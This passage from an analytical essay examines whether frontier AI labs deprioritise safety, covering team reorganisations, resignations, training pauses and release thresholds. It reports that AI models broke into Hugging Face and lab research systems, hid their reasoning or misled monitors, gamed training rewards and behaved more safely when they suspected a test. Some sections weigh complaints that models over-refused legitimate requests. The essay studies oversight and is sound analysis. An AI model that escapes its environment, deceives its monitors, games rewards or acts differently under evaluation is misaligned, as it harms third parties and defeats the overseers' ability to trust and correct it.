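These incidents are not clear cases of deprioritisation. OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring did not flag what its agents were doing, which is a failure of ability. Anthropic may have left out monitoring to save effort, or because nobody thought a test needed it. The frameworks probably contributed, because a lab that ties its safeguards to release has no deadline for installing them on a model it is still testing. Chan also thought the published evaluations might not represent how the labs had been using their models.

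### Reorganised teams

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up or rearranged its safety teams. After it dissolved the Superalignment team, a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in August 2024 that the staff working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. His estimate is one of the few public figures on safety staffing at any frontier lab. In February 2026, OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, created to help ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). In July, Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president.

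The most disputed case is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied this the next day, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

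The two accounts are closer than they look. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists and whether anyone has an overview. Constantin wrote that no single team did, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. (The outlet added that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.)

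A reorganisation is weak evidence that safety has become a lower priority. Safety staff who join the research teams may hear about problems earlier and have more say over how researchers train a model. Bamberger and Mulligan considered it a strength when privacy officers similarly made people within business units responsible for privacy. But safety staff may also find it harder to object once they report to someone whose main task is to build the model. We can't tell which happened at OpenAI without knowing whether the company ran fewer tests or acted on fewer of the results after July, and neither side has supplied those figures.

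### What resignations can show

David Robinson, who oversaw the reports for 12 launches, resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years there. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

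Robinson knew the release process as well as almost anyone, which makes his criticism hard to dismiss. He objects mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) describes his argument that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. A defender could answer that a lab learns things from real use that it can't learn from tests, and some of the ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues believed this too. The excerpts in these two reports don't identify a test that OpenAI skipped.

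Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

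Two Anthropic employees who had not resigned supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their posts are stronger evidence than most resignation letters because both still had jobs to lose. By their accounts, the problem is partly that nobody knows how to align such systems and partly that the labs choose to keep developing them anyway.

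Resignations and leaks are a biased sample, because employees who win an argument about testing or are content with a launch rarely call a journalist. Axios observed in February that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without great damage. The critics quoted in an article may also be a small share of a company's staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) draws on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who describe its struggle to keep a safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. If only 1% of them were deeply unhappy, that would still be 50 people, ten times the number of sources in the article. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre.

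Other pressures keep people quiet. Employees who own shares lose money if they damage the company before it goes public. Until 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements under which former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped these agreements after Vox reported on them. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, reportedly for alleged mishandling of sensitive information.

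Korbak, Wang and Balesni give the researchers' side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They do not claim that OpenAI fired them for raising a safety concern, and they praise its earlier openness and its work with outside investigators. They worry that colleagues will now be afraid to speak. If they are right, a drop in complaints could mean that fear had grown, so outsiders cannot infer much from a rise or fall in the number of complaints.

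### When the executives sign too

Selection bias is a smaller problem for *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them were from OpenAI. Those who signed include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, and write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

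The statement comes partly from the people who decide how fast to go, so it can't be attributed only to a few disgruntled staff. But the signatories admit only to pressure in general and do not identify any model that a lab released too early. The statement may also suit executives, because it makes governments responsible for a slowdown that companies could begin themselves. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed it, wrote that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

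Outsiders made a more direct accusation in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

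*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: that it warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Only the second concerns a requirement on Anthropic's own models, and it refers to the February policy revision. The charge that Anthropic did this "quietly" is hard to justify, since it published the new policy and Axios reported on it the following week. The signatories include Nobel laureates and Fields medallists, but few of them have seen Anthropic's release decisions from the inside. Their number shows how far the company's reputation has fallen among people who follow AI, but adds little to what the policy already proves.

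### Doubts about models that nobody has released

The newest report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), concerns decisions the labs have yet to make. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that the most advanced internal models had become difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some models hid their reasoning or gave the staff monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

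Some of these employees fear that executives will choose profit over safety, but so far the companies have kept the models in question from the public. A company can still benefit from a model without selling it. Mills describes a debate about reserving future models for internal use, where they could do research and help build their successors. A lab that did this would be using the models without having to pass its release gate.

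OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

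## When has safety work held up a more capable model?

Anthropic's security delay was one of several in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training that summer, and Anthropic disclosed other delays, from a day's wait before staff could use a new model to a month without changes to its training tasks. Most of this evidence comes from the labs' own posts, so it is one-sided too, but in the opposite direction from the leaks and resignations. A lab that has slowed down has good reason to say so, especially when it is about to sell shares to the public. It may also slow down to save money, satisfy the government or repair its reputation, and then attribute the decision to safety.

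### From a break-in to a pause

During the hacking tests of July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and parts of the company's own research systems. A research model that the company never intended to release did most of this. In response, OpenAI stopped research in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), makes it look less likely that the break-in happened because the company lacked the ability to stop it. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face, though this may overstate what the earlier monitors could have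 done, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. One of its teams had also seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise what it meant.

On 7 August, OpenAI issued a warning about Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the break-in. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only the goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

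Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

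OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and announced that it would release Astra soon. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The delay was short, though its exact length is unknown. OpenAI did not say when it put the large run on hold. The hold had begun by 18 August and probably not before the company discovered the break-in on 19 July, so it lasted at least ten days and probably no more than about six weeks. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date for Astra, so outsiders have nothing to compare the new date with.

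### What the delay cost and what it bought

The new monitoring is expensive. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model that it monitors. A research team with a fixed supply of 120 units could therefore spend 100 on the model and 20 on monitoring, and would give up a sixth of the work it could otherwise have done. (Unlike the 20% once pledged to the Superalignment team, this figure applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors.)

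OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its test environments, but gave no figures for either. It moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, so other work had to wait.

Some of the safeguards seem to have improved. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did.

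We cannot credit the pause with all of this, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects. The company also chose the tests and decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough for release, although it had promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing.

### Did the threshold or the break-in slow OpenAI down?

The framework committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical level until it had worked out further protections (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI published the framework in 2023, no model was close to that level. The company later acted on the threshold more than three weeks before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. This is good evidence that a condition written in advance can constrain a lab, even when it applies to the lab's most valuable model.

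The threshold doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes an OpenAI engineer, Michael Dalton, telling a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He said this earlier in the same week, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. The company had also treated some of its models as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, since February, yet it had not monitored the tests that went wrong in July.

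OpenAI gave differing accounts of the cause. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. Most plausibly, the break-in caused the general pause and the threshold added stricter requirements for Astra. Without the break-in, OpenAI would still have had to slow work on Astra, but might have done much less.

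OpenAI also began rewriting the framework just as it was having its first serious effect. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company wanted to update the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI had a good reason, since the July break-in happened during internal testing and it wanted rules that covered training as well as release. But a lab held back by a threshold also has a motive to move it, and OpenAI had already loosened the framework in 2025. In August, nobody outside the company could tell whether the new version would be stricter.

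### Other reasons to slow down

OpenAI's reputation was suffering by the time it paused. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were publicly demanding details of the break-in, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about it. But the critics wanted an explanation, which OpenAI could have given without stopping any training.

There is less evidence of government pressure. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, and none of the reports describes an order or a threat. However, the administration was designing a process for reviewing new models at the time, so the company may have hoped that restraint would earn it easier treatment.

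The risk of losing staff may have mattered more. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. Several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left, and a lab also needs to keep its researchers to build better models.

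OpenAI would also have wanted stronger test environments after July just to protect itself. The models had taken full control of one of its research clusters, so OpenAI, which could have prevented the damage, bore much of it. In the earlier example, the software team choosing between a feature and privacy bore only a tenth of the loss.

Self-protection explains the training pause about as well as safety does. It explains the limits on Astra less well, because a criminal who misused the released model would mostly harm other organisations. The limits also affect paying customers, and OpenAI warned them that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Saving money cannot explain either measure. Safety was probably the deciding reason for restricting Astra, though knowing that another break-in would be very embarrassing probably contributed.

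### Anthropic's earlier delays

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several delays. It was published on 31 August, a month after the company disclosed break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's April system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes another delay.

| When in 2026 | What Anthropic held up | How long |
|---|---|---|
| February | Training of Mythos Preview | Lost three days of training |
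| February | Widespread use of Mythos Preview by its own staff | 24 hours |
| April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| From April | Most new product features | Until teams met security targets, mostly by early summer |
| After the July incidents | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |

Anthropic discarded three days of training because the model had learned to game its rewards. For example, it addressed notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and added excessive caveats to score better for honesty. This was a safety problem, but it also made the model a worse product. A company interested only in quality might have made the same decision, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic does when safety and quality conflict.

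The month-long freeze is harder to explain as quality control alone. Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks and settings in which its models learn, faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It had also found that some training accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because the model may learn to hide its real reasons from them. Customers would hardly notice such a fault, so safety is a more convincing motive for fixing it.

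The freeze applied to changes in the environments, so it didn't stop training altogether, and it didn't solve the problem. According to figures from Anthropic's August Risk Report, cited in the blogger thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the accidental exposure affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and still affected 2.7% for the models released in June.

The pause in product features is the clearest reversal of the pattern in software companies, where feature delivery displaces privacy work. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. These worked like acceptance criteria, since no feature could displace the security work until a team had finished it. Anthropic's motives were mixed, because the effort also protected it from the huge commercial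 loss of having a model stolen. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran on its behalf, where the July incidents occurred.

### A model for selected partners

The longest delay was to Mythos Preview itself. In testing, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic released it to only a few partners, and only for defensive cybersecurity. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Amazon's cloud business and worked to protect existing software against such attacks. Anthropic announced no plan to sell the model more widely.

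According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Hacking, the most obvious danger from Mythos Preview, is not among the policy's main categories of risk, which are biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research. The company judged the model's catastrophic risk in those categories to be low.

The blogger thezvi finds that omission odd, but expects labs to act on an obvious danger even if their thresholds do not cover it, and to find a way around a threshold when a model crosses it without seeming dangerous. Anthropic went further than its policy required with Mythos Preview, which fits the first half of the prediction, but it could have released the model to everyone in April without breaking a promise.

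The stated reason seems to be the real one. In a draft announcement that leaked in March, before the launch, Anthropic already gave the risk of large-scale cyberattacks as its reason for starting with defenders (Fortune, 2026). The draft is only moderately strong evidence, since Anthropic wrote it for the public. Cost might also have played a part, because customers later complained about the cost of the related models, and limiting access is one way to ration an expensive product. But a company that was merely short of computing power would not need to restrict its partners to defensive work.

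The public waited about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with filters against misuse, while selected organisations could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. So safety work delayed general access for longer than OpenAI's two-week training pause, although Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

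### The model that stayed inside

Anthropic's August Risk Report revealed another unreleased model, Model 2, which the company says is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* presented the lack of a release plan as part of a story about rising risks.

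But Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release, and didn't claim to be holding it back for safety. Thezvi lists several plausible reasons for not releasing it: the model may be too specialised for customers or too dangerous, or Anthropic may worry that a release would speed up other labs. On one measure of general ability, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead. On a test of how well it could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, a result that would fit a model built for internal work.

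Model 2 is therefore a poor example of restraint. Anthropic uses it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks with little supervision, so any risk that it might sabotage research or escape remains. Anthropic also admits that its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in its models' abilities. This makes Anthropic less confident than before in its assessment of the risk, and a threshold can't delay a model if the tests can't show when the model has crossed it.

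### A pause that Anthropic said it did not need

When it published the Risk Report on 14 August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards, if followed, made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later. As far as the public knew, OpenAI was slowing down while its closest rival carried on. Anthropic had warned in its February policy that this situation could make the world less safe. A few weeks is too short a time to show whether a lab could keep slowing down while a rival carried on.

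The condition "if followed" is important. The same report disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the conversations of a large group of contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to this failure. Thezvi puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000 and traces the mistake to a label that marked their conversations as internal use. Anthropic considered the resulting risk low but was concerned that there might be other similar mistakes.

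At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused some work. It had stopped cybersecurity evaluations for a time and halted reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks, while it built a system to block models that tried to escape. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the announcement. Anthropic gave no dates, but if "several weeks" means at least three, the pause began by about 10 August, before the company argued that it did not need one. That earlier statement was about pausing whole models and the later one was about part of their training, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Still, someone who read only the first would have thought that Anthropic was carrying on as usual.

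In a letter that the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published on 10 August, members of Congress asked Anthropic for more information about its models' break-ins and raised the possibility of negligence. The letter cannot have caused the pause if Anthropic had already paused by then. Publicity is also an unlikely reason, since the company didn't disclose the pause for weeks, though it may explain why Anthropic eventually did. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan observes that the two labs appeared to be competing to seem more attentive to safety. Of Anthropic's decisions that summer, the pause seems to have had the strongest safety motive, but it came after the company's models had already broken into real systems.

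Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, welcomed both labs' pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Nobody outside Anthropic could have verified its pause, and the company chose what to pause and when to resume.

### Fewer refusals in September

By contrast, Anthropic's next models were less restrictive. Customers had complained that Fable and Mythos were expensive and too quick to refuse legitimate requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic said that its updated versions would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interventions over cybersecurity. Anthropic had a clear commercial motive, since it was about to go public.

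Anthropic's percentages don't show whether safety fell, because a filter can stop fewer questions and still catch the dangerous ones. Suppose a filter stops 1,000 biology questions a day, and only ten come from people who want to do harm. After an 85% cut, it stops 150. If a better filter still catches all ten dangerous questions, the 850 it no longer stops are all harmless. If Anthropic simply made the filter stop fewer questions at random, eight or nine of the dangerous ones will get through each day.

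Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, one of the updated models, helps only a little, because its results concern the model's behaviour and not the filters around it. The company found that the model behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but went along with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another of its models. OpenAI expects to relax its safeguards too. When it announced Astra's release in the same week, it said that users would face more interruptions than it ultimately intended, and that it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce them.

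## Are the causes the same, and where does the comparison fail?

Frontier labs have rushed safety tests before some launches and held back other models for weeks or months. Software companies deprioritise privacy for five main reasons: nobody turns it into a task, the result is hard to check, people consider it someone else's job, most of the harm falls on users, and deadlines favour work that managers can see. Some of these reasons apply even more strongly to the labs, but others apply only partly, and one hardly applies.

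### Thresholds on paper

Vague or missing requirements explain less at the labs than in ordinary software teams. A software team may never hear that stored locations should expire, whereas most frontier labs have written down which abilities they consider dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that nine of 12 published safety policies contained thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

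These thresholds have had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several AI developers announced in 2025 that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show it had crossed a threshold. A backlog item to respect users' privacy has no threshold that could trigger a similar warning.

The thresholds are clearer than what a company must do once a model reaches them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. No test can measure "sufficiently", so someone at OpenAI has to decide what it means for each model, much as a developer has to decide what respecting privacy means.

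The frameworks also have gaps. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in April 2025, and hacking was not among the main categories in Anthropic's policy when Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at it. This cause therefore holds in part, since it helps to explain harm from dangers the frameworks did not list, but not why a test for a listed danger would be rushed.

### Tests that a model may recognise

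Checking the result is even harder for model safety than for privacy. Testers can't try every prompt, and many models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. If they behave better when tested, the results will overstate their safety.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, such as coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They calculated how often each model would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real transcript. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer Anthropic's latest, so current models can probably do better.

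This study measured what models can do when asked, and the evidence on whether they use that ability is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists other experiments with less consistent results. In one, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

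*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. In one episode, the model's reasoning described the scene as a simulated evaluation in which refusing might be correct, but the model still carried out the hazardous instruction.

Suppose that suspecting a test really does lower the model's unsafe rate from 39% to 24%, and that the model never suspects a test in real use. If it suspects that it is being tested in 20% of test episodes, testers will measure an unsafe rate of 36%, close to the true 39%. If it suspects this in 80% of episodes, they will measure 27% and could approve a model they would have held back at 39%. Privacy testers rarely have this problem, because a database doesn't change its behaviour when it is audited.

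The difficulty of checking is therefore a cause in AI safety too, and a stronger one than in privacy. This difficulty may also grow. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A lab could then release a dangerous model even though it had followed its framework honestly and had not deprioritised safety.

### Who can stop a release?

Most of the designers Hadar and colleagues interviewed said privacy was not their responsibility. This cause does not apply directly to AI safety work, because frontier labs employ people whose whole job is to test models and build safeguards. Safety staff may instead lack authority, just as a privacy officer may be unable to hold back a feature.

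Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards an advanced model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

The board committee may have more than an oversight role. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that it "supposedly has an effective approval right", including the power to halt releases. When the directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Few privacy officers have a body like this above them. But the committee can use its power only if it learns of a problem in time.

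Safety concerns can also prevail when the people who raise them have no veto. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, the applied scientist whose findings could not change a launch had much less influence. But the OpenAI case shows only that the company's leaders can agree with their researchers, not what happens when they disagree.

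Some of the authority may lie outside the company. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer.

### A loss that outgrows the company

The software team in the earlier example bore only 10% of the loss from an incident, but a frontier lab can bear much more. For example, OpenAI's models compromised some of the company's own systems in July 2026, which gave it selfish reasons to improve its safeguards.

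The lab bears a smaller share of the harm as the harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion. If criminals use its model for a cyberattack that costs other companies $10 billion, lawsuits, fines and lost customers could cost the lab the full $10 billion or more. If its model causes $100 trillion of damage, the lab can lose at most 1% of that. In the worst case, the executives would die along with everyone else, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but that reason reflects the value they place on their own lives, a tiny part of the total loss.

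Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that experts see a similar imbalance. The researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which they could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and AI developers and bodies such as governments and regulators most responsible for reducing the risks. The researchers conclude that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives.

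The experts also estimated a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. That figure is an average of personal judgements, and the definition of catastrophe was broad. A financial loss of more than $100 billion could count, as could more than a million deaths.

This cause partly applies to AI safety. It is weaker than for privacy when the harm is moderate and the lab suffers much of it, and about as strong or stronger when the harm could be enormous. Safety frameworks concentrate on the enormous harms, where a lab's financial incentives are least adequate.

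### Launch dates

Deadlines affect safety work at AI labs much as they affect privacy work. OpenAI set GPT-4o's launch date before running the safety tests, and some o3 testers had less than a week for testing. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) accepts that a company may profit from safety if customers want it or if the company fears costly regulation, but argues that fierce competition can still distort the balance of costs and benefits.

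This cause holds, although deadlines do not always take priority. OpenAI delayed work on Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public for about two months. The privacy interviews contain few cases of a company postponing its most valuable product. That may be partly because most participants were too junior to see such decisions.

A manager who cuts privacy work may never have thought about backups, but executives at the labs can't easily claim that they didn't know what they were postponing. Mills reports that Sam Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, though several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People who recognise a danger may keep working at a speed that increases it because their standards slip gradually or because their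 companies are racing each other. Neither explanation depends on whether safety is a functional or a non-functional requirement.

### Standards that slip

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that labs may drift towards disaster without anyone deciding to neglect safety. It takes the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Normalisation of deviance occurs when people repeatedly break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they come to see the practice as normal.

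Functional requirements can also be deprioritised, as the *Challenger* disaster shows. The O-rings in the shuttle's solid rocket boosters had the function of sealing the joints. Engineers had found erosion on them and documented it openly, but each safe flight seemed to confirm that the erosion was acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the cold. By then, NASA had stopped requiring proof that a launch was safe and instead expected anyone who wanted to stop it to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers could not, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

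*Challenger* illustrates two of the four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues describe, production pressure and false assurance from past success. They also describe what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which safety information fails to reach the people who could act on it. An ordinary division of labour can cause this without any deliberate concealment. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had for years handled small faults with informal workarounds and had not reported them systematically. When a relief valve stuck open in 1979, they misunderstood the state of the reactor, and part of its core melted.

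The remaining mechanism is the weakening of independent oversight. Boeing modified its old 737 to compete with a new Airbus because designing a new aircraft would have been slower and more expensive. It added software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

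Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms at the frontier labs. The labs compete fiercely and treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence that their tests work. Safety staff may not be able to influence the people who decide whether to launch. The labs also write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft.

A run of safe releases can give false assurance. If every release carried a 2% chance of disaster, a lab would have about a two in three chance of making 20 releases without one, and its staff could sincerely believe that their procedures worked. Privacy teams face the same problem, since most teams that skip a day of privacy work never have a leak. For AI, past success is an even weaker guide because the next model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

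### Is it drift or learning?

Normalisation differs from deprioritisation in the strict sense, because nobody knowingly gives safety less than it needs. The staff follow the rules, but the rules or their interpretation have changed. If this happens at the labs, an investigator looking for the moment when somebody overrode a safety requirement may not find one.

Some of what went wrong inside the labs fits this account well. One of OpenAI's teams saw a warning sign weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company's leaders did not understand what it meant. This resembles the failure to pass on information at Three Mile Island. Nobody seems to have chosen to leave Anthropic's bioweapon filters off for its contractors, and nobody had a reason to check them because months passed without visible harm.

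The account fits the release decisions less well. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, whereas the Morton Thiokol engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous. Labs have also announced and defended their main policy changes in public, which looks more like deliberate choice than gradual drift.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analogy. The full evidence for normalisation exists only after a disaster, so they can show that the situation at the labs is consistent with normalisation but not that it is happening. Resignations and revised policies could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. A worrying flaw in a model can be hard to distinguish from normal behaviour, whereas people can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion. Frontier labs also employ many safety researchers and discuss these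 risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

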